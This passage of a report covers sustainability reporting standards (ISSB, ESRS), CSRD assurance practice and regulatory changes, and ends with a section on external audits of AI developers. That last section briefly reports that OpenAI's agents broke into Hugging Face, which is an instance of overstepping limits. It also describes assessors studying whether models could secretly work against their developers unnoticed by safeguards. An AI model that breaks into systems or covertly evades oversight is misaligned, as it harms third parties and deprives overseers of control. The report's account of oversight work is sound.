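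### From many frameworks to two

The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting rules that most countries outside the United States use, created the ISSB in November 2021 to write common standards for investors. In 2022 the Foundation absorbed two bodies whose frameworks had competed for the same readers, the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the organisation that wrote the SASB standards. The TCFD disbanded in 2023 and the Foundation took over its monitoring of companies' climate disclosures, while GRI stayed independent.

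In June 2023 the ISSB issued IFRS S1, which sets general rules for reporting sustainability risks and opportunities, and IFRS S2, which covers climate. According to the IFRS Foundation, S2 builds on the TCFD's recommendations and includes industry requirements derived from SASB. Under S1, a company may claim compliance only if it meets every requirement of the ISSB's standards, whereas "in line with the TCFD" was a loose phrase.

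The European Commission adopted the first ESRS in July 2023. EFRAG had drafted two general standards and ten on topics such as climate, pollution and a company's own workforce, and the CSRD made them compulsory. On 3 July 2026 the Commission adopted a much shorter version. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments objected (Linklaters, *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard*, 2026). The revised ESRS appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September and were set to enter into force on 10 November, according to Mondaq (2026).

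Companies must use the revised ESRS for financial years that begin in 2027 or later. For 2026 they can choose the old version, the revised one, or the old one with some of the new exemptions, as long as they state their choice.

### What a practitioner can now test on climate

IAS Plus' *IFRS S2*, a summary on a website that Deloitte runs, goes through the ISSB's climate requirements paragraph by paragraph. EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2025) is the near-final EU climate standard, which the Commission adopted after changing the rules on boundaries and transition plans. Both sets ask only for material information, and their main requirements overlap:

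| Subject | IFRS S2 | Revised ESRS |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Gross tonnes in scopes 1, 2 and 3 | Gross tonnes in scopes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Purchased electricity | Location-based figure, with information about contracts for clean power | Location-based and market-based figures |
| Targets | Emissions covered, dates, progress, and the gross target behind any net one | Targets, and how they compare with limiting warming to 1.5°C |
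| Carbon credits | Planned use in meeting targets | Projects the company finances through credits |
| Energy | No general requirement | Consumption and mix |
| Money | Assets and activities exposed to climate risks, and expected financial effects | Expected financial effects, after a long delay |

These requirements help most with claims that previously had no criteria. A practitioner could not test the brewery's claim that its strategy was "aligned with net zero", because the brewery had not specified scopes, dates or a limit on offsets. Under S2 it would have to disclose which emissions its target covers, the base year and the end date. If it planned to halve its emissions and offset the rest, it would also have to publish the 50% cut and explain its planned use of carbon credits. The practitioner could check each item against board papers and budgets. Readers could see what the brewery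 meant by "net zero", although S2 does not settle whether a 50% cut should count as that.

The revised ESRS add 1.5°C as a benchmark for climate plans. In *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS* (2026), the Belgian auditors' institute (IBR-IRE) explains that a company may still publish a plan with targets incompatible with 1.5°C, but must be open about the gap. A practitioner can therefore object if the company implies that its plan is compatible.

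The EU standards also address the brewery's new bottling plant, whose gas use had emitted 720 tonnes of carbon dioxide since July. EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS* (2026), the text of the main general standard, lets the brewery leave the plant out until the following year if it bought the plant as a subsidiary, but the brewery must explain the effect on its figures. Both 9,000 and 9,720 tonnes could comply, but the practitioner now has a rule to check them against.

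S2 relies on the GHG Protocol for measurement and names the 2004 edition of the Protocol's corporate standard. Even after the Protocol's revision, companies reporting under S2 will have to keep using that edition until the ISSB amends S2.

### Child labour at a cobalt mine

The ISSB and the EU differ most over which topics a company has to report. Under the ISSB's financial materiality, a company must report topics that could reasonably be expected to affect its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. Under the EU's double materiality, it must also report topics where it has a material effect on people or the environment, including through its products and suppliers.

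Suppose the boiler manufacturer sells 100,000 boilers a year, each with a wireless thermostat. Every thermostat contains a battery with five grams of cobalt, so the company's products use 500 kilograms a year, worth perhaps €25,000. Campaigners then show that children dig ore at a mine whose cobalt ends up in the batteries.

Under the ESRS, the manufacturer is connected to this harm even though it has never dealt with the mine. EFRAG uses the example of cobalt and child labour in its text, and traces the link through the suppliers, the smelter, the minerals trader and the mining company. The manufacturer has to judge how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Any one of these can make the harm severe enough to report, so the manufacturer can't leave it out just because the amount of cobalt is small.

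Under the ISSB standards, the manufacturer would consider how the mine could affect it financially. If it could switch cheaply to batteries without cobalt, no law stopped it from selling the thermostats, and no customer or lender had complained, it could reasonably conclude that the child labour would not affect its prospects and leave it out of its report. An assurer could then give the report a clean conclusion with reasonable assurance. If a large retailer threatened to drop the thermostats, the topic would become reportable under both sets of standards, although nothing at the mine had changed.

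The ISSB rejects the common description of its approach as "outside-in", meaning that it covers only the world's effects on the company. In guidance quoted by EIN Presswire, it calls the description "incomplete, and therefore incorrect", because harm that a company causes can become a financial risk. The approach therefore covers much of the harm a company causes, but not harm that costs the company little. The ISSB also sets no minimum amount or time horizon, so a company must judge whether a cost that may arise in twenty years counts.

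Financial materiality makes a practitioner's job simpler because the users are investors and lenders making one kind of decision. But these users depend on the company's own view of which harms will become expensive. Filip Gregor, a member of EFRAG's sustainability board, argues in *Europe just simplified sustainability reporting* (2026) that investors need objective data on impacts to make their own assessments.

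Companies subject to both regimes cannot assume that one report will satisfy both. EFRAG and the IFRS Foundation published guidance in 2024 showing that the two sets of standards agree closely on climate disclosures and on the meaning of financial materiality. But the EU has not recognised the ISSB standards as equivalent to its own, and can do so only for standards that apply double materiality. IBR-IRE also warns that complying with the revised ESRS does not automatically mean complying with the ISSB's S1 and S2.

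### Fair presentation and compliance

The ISSB's *IFRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* (2023) requires the report as a whole to give a complete, neutral and accurate picture, so complying with each specific requirement may not be enough. The revised ESRS impose the same duty and call any information a company adds to meet it "entity-specific disclosures".

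The ESRS topical standards cover pollution, waste and affected communities, but have no metric for whether a dam is stable. If a mining company stores its waste behind dams, as Vale did, and reports under the ESRS, a practitioner who tests only compliance could find every required item in place and finish. Under fair presentation, the practitioner has to consider whether a report that omits dam stability lets readers understand the company's most serious threat to people. It does not, so the company would have to add information such as a list of its dams with the date and result of each one's latest independent review.

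The company can draw that disclosure from existing sources. EFRAG's text suggests GRI's standards and the ISSB's industry guidance, and SASB's mining standard already calls for an inventory of waste dams. If the company writes its own metric, it must base it on reasonable, supportable and verifiable information. The practitioner must still test the metric for suitability, because the presumption that the ESRS are suitable does not cover what the company adds.

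EFRAG had advised that applying the ESRS, with additions where necessary, should be "presumed" to achieve fair presentation, which is also the ISSB's formula. Late in the process, the Commission changed this to "results in" fair presentation. Applying the ESRS still includes adding whatever is missing, so the mining company could not leave out its dams by arguing that, under the new wording, a report that follows the standards is fair by definition.

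### What companies still decide

Each company still makes its own materiality assessment. Under the revised ESRS it may work "top-down", drawing conclusions from its business model, industry and locations without scoring every possible impact. According to Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026), there are no standard numerical thresholds or industry templates. IBR-IRE expects reviewers to focus on how well the company justified its conclusions and whether it properly examined the less obvious topics.

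The ESRS do give the practitioner a clear rule for possible human rights violations. Severity takes precedence over likelihood, so the mining company could not leave its dams out of the report just because a collapse is improbable. The rules on consultation are looser. A company must consider the results of any talks with affected people that it held as part of its normal checks on harm. It need not hold separate talks for the report, so a company that has never spoken to the villagers below its dams has no results to consider.

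Both sets of standards cover the same group of businesses as the company's accounts. This settles which subsidiaries count, but not how to treat the foundry that the boiler manufacturer runs but its partner controls financially. The original ESRS combined financial and operational control. EFRAG advised starting from financial control and adding a figure based on operational control if the first gave an incomplete picture. PwC's *ESRS (2026)* (2026) explains that the Commission instead let companies use any of the GHG Protocol's three approaches, so the manufacturer could again report 36,000, 44,000 or 56,000 tonnes for scope 1.

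S2 and the revised ESRS do make one of these choices more visible, because both require a company to report the emissions of its consolidated group separately from any others it counts. If the manufacturer reports 56,000 tonnes, readers will see that 20,000 come from outside the group. But if it chooses financial control and reports 36,000, it has nothing to separate, and its 8,000-tonne share of the foundry's emissions would appear only under investments in scope 3.

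Scope 3 figures are still estimates, but companies have less freedom in making them than under the GHG Protocol alone. The ISSB and the EU both require companies to use all reasonable and supportable information they can get without "undue cost or effort". The manufacturer estimated its steel emissions at 20,000 tonnes by multiplying its spending by an industry average, and at 6,000 tonnes using its supplier's own data. If the supplier publishes that data, the manufacturer can hardly justify the higher figure, and the practitioner can treat it as a misstatement. The manufacturer may still use averages where better data would mean questioning hundreds of small firms, and EU law now limits what large companies can demand from small suppliers.

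Between those two cases, what counts as "undue" depends on the company's size and resources and on the value of the information to readers. Two similar companies could reach different answers, and a practitioner might accept both.

The fourth area is anticipated financial effects, meaning what sustainability risks are likely to cost. Suppose several countries are considering a ban on new gas boilers from 2035, which would remove €200 million of the manufacturer's yearly sales. Under the revised ESRS, a company may give a single amount or a range, or omit numbers if it cannot isolate the effect, if the uncertainty would make them useless, or if it lacks the skills to produce them. A practitioner cannot know whether governments will pass the ban, but can check whether the company's reason for omitting numbers is true. If the finance department has already shown the board a €200 million forecast,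 the company cannot plausibly claim to lack the skills.

Few practitioners will face this question soon under EU rules, because companies that already report may omit nearly all numbers on anticipated effects for reporting years before 2030, and companies new to reporting may omit them for their first four years.

### The argument over the 2026 revision

The Commission cut the number of mandatory datapoints, the individual items a company must disclose, by 61%. EFRAG's draft had removed 489 of them, according to Covington (2026), which implies a fall from about 800 to a little over 300. The original ESRS required some disclosures regardless of materiality. Now every item must pass a materiality test, and a company "shall not" disclose a prescribed item that fails it, except as clearly identified supplementary information. EFRAG had proposed only that companies be "not required" to disclose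 such items.

The revision is partly meant to cut costs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) cites EFRAG's estimate that companies will save an average of 34% of their reporting costs over five years. That is €3.7 billion in total, or about €4.7 billion including savings for their suppliers and customers. EFRAG made these estimates for its own draft, before the Commission's changes. The audit firm Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* also cautions that having fewer datapoints may not reduce work proportionally.

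The revision could also make the criteria easier to work with. Important facts are easier to find in a shorter report, and practitioners can spend more time on each one. The ban on immaterial items addresses the EU's worry that practitioners were inadvertently pushing companies to disclose information nobody needed. A company unsure whether its auditor would object to a missing item had good reason to include it.

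Critics accept much of this. Gregor calls the simplification "a genuine achievement" and welcomes the emphasis on fair presentation. He objects to the points on which the Commission overruled EFRAG, above all the free choice of emissions boundary. He thinks this lets companies pick whichever boundary makes them look best, while saving them little or no work.

He also objects to the new threshold for reporting human rights incidents, which covers only cases that are "substantiated and verified". If a company receives 40 complaints of discrimination and its personnel department substantiates six, it reports six. IBR-IRE replies that the change avoids publishing unproven accusations, but says companies will need clear internal rules for deciding which cases qualify. Those rules are entity-developed criteria within an official standard. *Revised EU Sustainability Reporting Standards Adopted*,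 published by Frank Bold, where Gregor works, adds that companies less committed to human rights tend to report fewer incidents.

The environmental group WWF opposed the cuts themselves. Its policy officer told EUbusiness that less reporting creates blind spots and "fuels greenwashing".

The number of datapoints is a poor guide to whether criteria are suitable, because the length of a list doesn't determine how precise its items are. WWF's argument is therefore strongest where the cuts removed information readers needed, and the duty of fair presentation should restore some of it. Gregor's argument is harder to answer, because letting companies choose their boundary freely makes their figures less comparable.

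A company could also misuse the ban on immaterial items by claiming that it forbids publishing an awkward figure. The practitioner then has to judge whether the figure could influence readers, and will need the company to have documented its reasons. In exceptional cases, the revised ESRS also let a company omit information that would seriously harm its commercial position, but the company must say so each time.

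### Who uses the ISSB standards

The ISSB cannot make companies use its standards, which become compulsory only where governments or regulators adopt them. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) counted 35 jurisdictions that had adopted them by 22 July 2026, and 11 more that planned to. S&P Global had counted 21 adopters at the start of the year.

In 2025 the ISSB spoke of 36 jurisdictions that were using or moving towards its standards, but only 14 had taken binding decisions to adopt both S1 and S2, according to the pensions magazine IPE. The total of 36 includes places where the standards are voluntary, so it overstates how many companies have to follow them. Many countries also alter the text or adopt only the climate standard. Britain published its own version of both standards in February 2026.

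Some governments have become more cautious. Brazil was an early adopter, and listed companies there were due to publish their first compulsory reports in 2027. In June 2026 its securities regulator changed the rule to let companies either apply the standards or explain why they have not. In July, South Korea instead expanded its planned requirement, lowering the asset threshold for listed companies that must start reporting in 2028 from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion. It cited the effect of conflict in the Middle East on energy prices. The United States has not adopted the standards, and in May the SEC proposed to rescind its own climate disclosure rules, which had never taken effect.

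The ISSB amended S2 in December 2025, after companies complained that parts of the emissions requirements were impractical. The amendments apply from 2027, and BDO's *ISSB publishes Amendments to IFRS S2* describes them as targeted. Banks and other financial firms may limit the investments category of scope 3 to emissions from their loans and investments. A bank that lends to a cement maker still counts a share of the cement maker's emissions, but a bank that only helps the company sell bonds can leave them out. Financial firms also have more choice in how they classify borrowers by industry.

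Two further changes affect companies in any sector. If a regulator or stock exchange requires part of a group to measure emissions by a method other than the GHG Protocol, the group may use that method for that part in its S2 report. Companies may also use locally required factors to convert other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide equivalent. Ten tonnes of leaked methane would count as 250 tonnes in a country that still prescribes a factor of 25, and about 280 tonnes under the factor of 28.

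## Mandatory assurance in practice since 2024

The CSRD gave large European companies common reporting criteria and required them to have their reports assured, starting with reports for 2024. The requirement applied first to listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. The practitioner must give at least limited assurance on everything the ESRS require and on the process the company used to choose its topics. The assurance also covers the company's figures under the EU taxonomy, a legal list of activities that count as environmentally sustainable.

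When mandatory assurance began, several governments had not yet written the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive into national law, and the EU had no standard for how practitioners should carry out the assurance.

### Starting without an assurance standard

Seven member states, including Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, had not written the CSRD into national law by the end of 2025. EY (2026) analysed 196 companies' ESRS reports for 2025 and found that national law required only 96 of the companies to use the standards. The other 100 did so voluntarily, mostly in countries that were late in adopting the law.

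The CSRD required the European Commission to adopt limited assurance standards by 1 October 2026 and allowed countries to use their own standards until then. The Dutch accountants' body updated its national standard, which it had based on ISAE 3000, and published templates for the assurance report. In Spain, the securities regulator and the accounting institute recommended that practitioners take account of ISSA 5000 and the guidelines of the CEAOB, the committee of EU audit regulators.

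Accountancy Europe, which represents national accountancy bodies, looked at 52 large EU companies that published their 2024 reports by the end of March 2025. Its *ESRS sustainability statements* reports that 67% of the assurance engagements followed ISAE 3000 and the rest followed national standards. The practical difference may have been smaller than it appears, because a national standard can itself follow ISAE 3000 closely, as the Dutch one does.

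The CEAOB wrote its guidelines because the European Commission (2024) had asked for "high-level and risk-based" guidelines that would reduce the burden on companies and prepare for an EU standard. The committee adopted them on 30 September 2024, three months before the end of the first reporting year. They call for little testing and do not cover ethics or the decision to accept an engagement. They are not binding unless a member state makes them so.

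The guidelines are firmer on how a company chooses its topics. CEAOB asks practitioners to check that the published description of the process matches what the company did, and that the process meets the ESRS. Suppose the boiler manufacturer reports that it reviewed its suppliers for harm to people and found nothing material. The practitioner should establish that the review took place and whether it went far enough down the supply chain to reach the cobalt mine where children work. If the practitioner believes the process missed a material topic, the conclusion has to reflect that.

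### Dutch companies before and after

The most detailed evidence on the first year comes from the Netherlands. Kamp-Roelands examined the annual reports of all 75 companies in the three main Dutch share indices for 2023, when assurance was voluntary, and for 2024. Research assistants coded each assurance report by hand, and she reviewed their work.

| Assurance reports | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
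| Total | 45 | 63 |
| Covering only specific indicators | 15 | 4 |
| Using the CSRD and ESRS as criteria | 0 | 57 |
| Using only the company's own criteria | 16 | 3 |
| Limited assurance only | 37 | 59 |
| Limited and reasonable assurance combined | 5 | 4 |
| Reasonable assurance only | 3 | 0 |
| With a qualified conclusion | 2 | 0 |
| With an emphasis of matter paragraph | 2 | 59 |

The Netherlands had not put the CSRD into national law, so the companies were responding to a duty they expected. Two of the five in-scope companies without assurance, Azerion and Flow Traders, cited the missing law as their reason. The other three were a bus maker in financial trouble, a company with a different financial year and a newcomer to the index that still reported under the older rules.

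Assurance was already spreading before the directive applied. The number of Dutch index companies with assurance rose from 32 in 2020 to 45 in 2023, then to 63 in 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, the number rose from 42 to 60 among companies in the CSRD's first phase and stayed at three among the smaller companies outside it. This is weak evidence, because only about ten companies were outside the first phase, but it suggests that the directive caused most of the 2024 increase.

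The change in criteria matters more than the increase in assurance reports. In 2023, practitioners assessed 16 companies solely against the companies' own criteria, and another 19 against GRI's standards plus the company's additions. In 2024, 57 of the 63 engagements used the same published criteria. Companies can no longer have only a few favourable indicators assured, and readers no longer have to search an annual report for the symbols marking assured figures.

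Part of the earlier problem persisted in the assurance of the double materiality assessment, which companies use to decide what to report. Kamp-Roelands found that some auditors concluded only that the assessment matched the company's own description of it, although the CSRD required them to assess the process itself. A company with a superficial process could therefore pass if it described that process accurately.

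The level of assurance fell in 2024. DSM-Firmenich, the lighting company Signify and the postal company PostNL had reasonable assurance in 2023 and moved to limited or combined assurance. Philips kept reasonable assurance, but on fewer figures. Three more companies with combined engagements, including Air France-KLM, dropped the reasonable assurance part. All 18 additional engagements in 2024 were for limited assurance.

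In 2023, two of the 45 companies used certification firms, Lloyd's Register and DNV, but auditors signed all 63 reports for 2024. Each of the four largest audit firms gained four clients.

### Many warnings and few qualifications

None of the 63 assurance conclusions on Dutch companies' first CSRD reports, for 2024, was qualified. In 2023, KPMG had qualified two, on the scope 3 emissions of DSM-Firmenich and the insurance-related emissions of the insurer ASR. There had been good reason to expect more qualified conclusions under the new rules. Of the 63 companies, 21 had obtained no assurance for 2023, and another 13 had it only for certain indicators. Their data collection systems were new to outside checking, and much of the information had to come from suppliers.

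Emphasis of matter paragraphs, which draw attention to something in the company's report without changing the auditor's conclusion, became almost universal. In 54 of the 59, the auditor pointed to limits in the reliability of the data, the subjectivity of the materiality assessment, or both. The wording closely followed the Dutch accountants' templates. Only five paragraphs, all for mid-sized companies, dealt with more specific matters, such as the emissions from a particular transaction.

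A warning that appears in nearly every report can't help a reader decide which reports to distrust, but auditors may have found such warnings convenient. Kamp-Roelands suggests that they asked clients to describe their uncertainties so that the assurance report could refer to the description. She also asks how large an uncertainty must be to warrant a qualified conclusion. The Dutch regulator accepted that large companies and audit firms would need time to improve, which may have encouraged auditors to be patient.

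The wider European picture for 2024 was similar. Accountancy Europe found no qualified conclusions among its 52 companies, and half of the reports drew attention to some matter without qualifying the conclusion. Outside that sample, it identified these causes of qualified conclusions:

- The company made errors in its climate disclosures, left out material information or reported scope 3 emissions inconsistently.
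- It failed to report required figures on the materials it used, or lacked the data.
- It relied on information from third parties that nobody had verified.
- Its EU taxonomy disclosures were incomplete.

Accountancy Europe also lists unverified third-party data among the reasons for emphasis and other warning paragraphs, so some practitioners qualified their conclusions because of this weakness while others only added a warning. The difference may be justified, since the missing evidence could affect 2% of one company's emissions and 60% of another's. A reader can't tell from a standard warning how much of the total is affected.

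Another explanation for the clean conclusions is that practitioners had errors corrected before publication. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) reviewed first-year work at the six firms that audit the country's listed companies and other public interest entities. AFM's *CSRD assurance* gives examples of interventions by assurance teams that improved the reports. GRC Report's *Dutch Regulator Maps Out Four Pillars for Stronger CSRD Assurance* adds that some of these corrections made emissions disclosures more complete. This agrees with the American evidence that practitioners find understatements, but the examples do not show how many errors remained.

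Securities regulators found weaknesses in companies' reporting despite clean assurance conclusions. According to Accountancy Europe's *Fourth CSRD practice forum meeting report* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority's review in October 2025 found companies' efforts encouraging overall, but asked for less boilerplate, more company-specific judgement and clearer disclosures about materiality. Vague disclosures may still comply with the ESRS, so practitioners would not necessarily have had grounds to qualify their conclusions.

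### The second year

Reports for 2025 give an early indication of whether first-year caution was temporary. EY reviewed the 196 companies from its previous year's study that had published by 31 March 2026, and 193 had an assurance report. About 89% had limited assurance only, the same share as the year before. The proportion with reasonable assurance on selected figures fell from 10.7% to 9.2%, and one German financial company had it on the whole report. The three companies without assurance were in countries where it was not compulsory, and all had limited assurance the year before.

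EY found one qualified conclusion. O'Connell (2026), in *Wave One, Year Two*, also found one among the first 13 Irish reports for 2025, where the auditor could not get enough evidence that the company's water meter data were accurate and complete. Both may refer to the same company, since EY's sample included three from Ireland and neither source names the company.

A rare qualification concerned water meters, even though water is far easier to measure than supply-chain emissions. A metered volume has a correct value, and missing records leave gaps in the evidence for it. A scope 3 estimate can be much less certain and still comply if the company uses a permitted method and explains its assumptions. All 13 Irish reports included a section on inherent limitations, most often covering forward-looking information, estimates and emissions data. The Dutch auditors had usually put the same points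 in an emphasis paragraph, so differences between countries in the number of such paragraphs partly reflect local templates.

These samples contain mainly large companies that publish early. They may underrepresent companies that are in dispute with their practitioner or still searching for records, which may well publish late. EY and PwC, where O'Connell works, also sell assurance. EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026) covers a much larger set of 905 assured reports for 2025, but focuses more on how companies applied the ESRS than on what practitioners concluded.

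In the second year, all the companies in EY's sample published at least some comparative figures for earlier periods. In 149 of the 193 assurance reports, however, the practitioner did not explicitly state whether the assurance covered those figures.

### How the step up to reasonable assurance ended

The original CSRD required the Commission to assess whether auditors and companies could feasibly move to reasonable assurance, a higher level of assurance. If they could, the Commission was to adopt standards for it by 1 October 2028. In February 2025 the Commission proposed removing this possible move as part of the Omnibus, a package of cuts to sustainability rules.

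Parliament and the governments agreed on Directive (EU) 2026/470, usually called Omnibus I, which appeared in the Official Journal on 26 February 2026 and entered into force on 18 March, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update* (2026). Member states have a year to write it into national law. One reason for dropping the reasonable assurance standards, according to the preamble to the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), was to avoid increasing companies' costs.

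The directive also reduces the number of companies that must report. The CSRD would eventually have covered all large companies and most listed smaller ones. The new rules apply only to companies with both more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees on average. A commodity trader with €2 billion in sales and 800 employees is therefore exempt, even if the goods it trades cause large emissions.

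An earlier directive had already given a two-year delay to companies due to start with reports for 2025 or 2026, but not to those that started with 2024. O'Connell notes that some of this last group will eventually fall outside the new thresholds, but that in Ireland the old rules apply until the government changes national law.

Omnibus I makes several smaller changes for practitioners:

- An audit firm needs at least one approved auditor to lead its sustainability work, but the firm itself no longer has to meet the ownership and management rules that apply to financial audit firms.
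- Auditors from outside the EU, whose clients have securities listed there, can use a simplified registration for financial years starting between 2025 and 2030. During that time they are exempt from EU oversight of this work.
- Practitioners have to respect new limits on what reporting companies can demand from suppliers with up to 1,000 employees. A company that uses estimates where such a supplier lawfully declines to answer still complies, so the practitioner can't treat the missing answer as a breach.

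Omnibus I moved the Commission's deadline for the EU's limited assurance standard from 1 October 2026, the date in the original CSRD, to 1 July 2027. Kamp-Roelands and CEAOB cite the earlier date. The directive extended the deadline even though its preamble acknowledges that the lack of a common standard had contributed to companies' complaints about assurance.

### Whether the EU was right to stop at limited assurance

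Cost is the main argument for stopping at limited assurance. Among the 52 companies in Accountancy Europe's first-year sample, the estimated fee for sustainability assurance averaged 19% of the financial audit fee and ranged from 2% to 76%. Most of that work was limited assurance, and reasonable assurance would cost considerably more.

ESRS reports are also difficult to assure because they combine emissions from metered gas with descriptions of how a company treats its neighbours, and practitioners have much less experience of examining the latter in depth. The ESRS have just changed, so companies would have been preparing for closer checks while learning new rules. Some evidence supports limited assurance, since American companies' carbon figures improved in a market where most engagements were limited.

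Braam and his colleagues found a smaller gap between what companies said and how they performed only when the companies had reasonable assurance, though this may reflect which companies choose it. Another concern, based on the Dutch figures, is that a legal minimum can become the normal choice even for companies that used to do more.

A simple calculation shows what such a company gains and loses. Suppose it publishes ten disclosures, each with a 20% chance of a material error in the draft. Limited assurance misses half of these errors and reasonable assurance misses one in ten:

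| What the company buys | Expected material errors left in the report | Risk of an error in each of the two main figures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance on two main figures, nothing on the other eight | 1.64 | 2% |
| Limited assurance on all ten | 1.00 | 10% |
| Reasonable assurance on two, limited on eight | 0.84 | 2% |

The second arrangement makes the report more accurate overall than the first, but the two figures that readers probably use most are five times as likely to contain a material error. The third arrangement is better on both measures but costs more.

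Omnibus I still allows companies to choose reasonable assurance, but few do. The share of German companies in EY's sample with reasonable assurance on some figures fell from 35% to 26% in the second year, although Germany had not yet made any assurance compulsory. Some may have cut back because their reports had become longer and more expensive to assure. They could return to reasonable assurance once their systems improve, but the EU has removed the one future date that gave reluctant companies a reason to prepare.

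The EU also gave up more than it needed to by dropping the provision for reasonable assurance. The Commission had to test feasibility before adopting anything, so keeping the provision would have left it free to decide against reasonable assurance in 2028. It could also have considered reasonable assurance for scope 1 and 2 emissions alone, where practitioners can trace fuel and electricity to invoices. Objections based on cost and immature data are strong for a full sustainability report but much weaker for these emissions.

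### The draft EU standard

The Commission is preparing the limited assurance standard. It first asked the CEAOB for technical advice in 2024 and revised the request in early 2026. According to Accountancy Europe's *Audit policy update* (2026), the committee was to start from ISSA 5000 and recommend changes for the EU by 30 September 2026. It could propose additions on matters that ISSA 5000 does not address, such as double materiality, fair presentation, taxonomy figures and the digital tagging of reports, and the deletion of anything that does not apply in the EU or contradicts EU law.

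On 12 November 2026, the Commission announced a consultation on the resulting draft. It is seeking views on the CEAOB's advice and the proposed changes to the international standard until 18 January 2027, The Brussels Times reports. In a statement quoted in Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026), the Commission said keeping to limited assurance makes the requirement "proportionate" while preserving independent scrutiny.

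The amount of testing will probably be disputed, because the CEAOB's 2024 guidelines call for less work than ISSA 5000 does. Companies complained to EU lawmakers about the work assurance providers did, so they have reason to want a list of what is enough. A fixed list would make it easier for practitioners to refuse extra work, but also easier for them to overlook something unusual about a particular company.

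In June 2025, Accountancy Europe (2025) argued that the EU's limited assurance standard should stay close to ISSA 5000, which sets principles and leaves practitioners to design procedures for each company's risks. An assurance firm that works in several countries could then use one method. This would benefit Accountancy Europe's members, but also multinationals whose subsidiaries use different auditors. Accountancy Europe also questioned the Commission's plan to issue guidelines on the "necessary procedures" for limited assurance before the standard was ready.

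The Commission will have less than six months between the end of the consultation and its deadline. It intends to issue the standard as a delegated act, a form of EU law that it adopts itself and that Parliament or national governments can block. Practitioners normally begin planning during the year they will examine, so some will have to start work on 2027 reports before they know the final rules. ISSA 5000 will be in effect by then, but EY considers it unclear which standard will govern ESRS reports from 2027. Practitioners may have to rely on national standards again.

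### California, Australia and the SEC

Other governments planned to begin with limited assurance and move up, but for a narrower set of information than the EU:

| Rules | What the practitioner checks | First level | Planned next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, CSRD | The whole sustainability report | Limited, from reports for 2024 | None since February 2026 |
| California, SB 253 | Scope 1 and 2 emissions at first | Limited, from 2026 | Reasonable, from 2030 |
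| Australia | Climate disclosures | Limited on some items in a company's first reporting year | Reasonable on all of them from its fourth year |
| United States, SEC rule | Material scope 1 and 2 emissions | Limited, for 2029 at the largest companies | Reasonable, for 2033 |

California passed SB 253 in 2023 for American companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Their reports must include scope 3 emissions from 2027, and the California Air Resources Board can require limited assurance on those emissions from 2030. The board signalled in late 2025 that it would not require assurance for the first reports, a larger concession than the CEAOB's first-year relief from risk assessment. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued in 2024 to block the law, arguing that compulsory disclosure violates companies' freedom of speech.

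Australia's requirements began with the largest companies, for financial years starting from January 2025. In a company's first year, limited assurance covers scope 1 and 2 emissions, climate governance and the description of climate risks and opportunities. In the second and third years, it covers all the climate disclosures. On the original timetable, the first companies need reasonable assurance starting with their reports for 2028, the year the EU would have decided whether to introduce it.

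Australia's plan is more ambitious than California's because it eventually requires reasonable assurance on scope 3 estimates and on companies' accounts of their future risks. California's move to reasonable assurance in 2030 covers only scopes 1 and 2, for which most large companies already have invoices and meter readings.

The SEC adopted its climate rule in March 2024 and suspended it the following month after companies and states sued. It stopped defending the rule in court in March 2025 and proposed to rescind it in May 2026. The rule would have applied only to companies that file reports with the SEC, and only the largest would have had to move to reasonable assurance. SB 253 also covers privately owned companies, so state law requires some American businesses to obtain assurance even though the SEC's rule would not have covered them.

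## Attesting AI developers' safety claims

Governments have begun to ask for outside checks on AI developers, but the criteria for these checks are about as settled as those for corporate emissions were in the 1990s. A developer can already obtain assurance that it ran certain safety tests, if it has specified exactly which tests it requires. Nobody can yet give meaningful assurance that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is the claim readers care about most.

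### What companies and states have promised

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they voluntarily agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether it works, and have an independent board committee oversee both.

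The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they will hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards they will need, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledges remain voluntary, although CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the president called them "morally binding".

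OpenAI has already named four outside assessors. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over the summer, and California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
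- METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These research projects may well find problems that a checklist would miss, but they are not assurance engagements, because OpenAI has made no statement for the assessors to test against criteria. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm safety claims or add evidence for them.

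Three states passed laws on AI audits in 2026, which the campaign group behind Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises. Together with the accord and OpenAI's agreements, they supply these criteria:

| Arrangement | What it requires | Criteria it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor for each of six companies | None yet; each company sets its own minimum standards |
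| OpenAI's agreements | Four assessors with access to internal systems | None announced |
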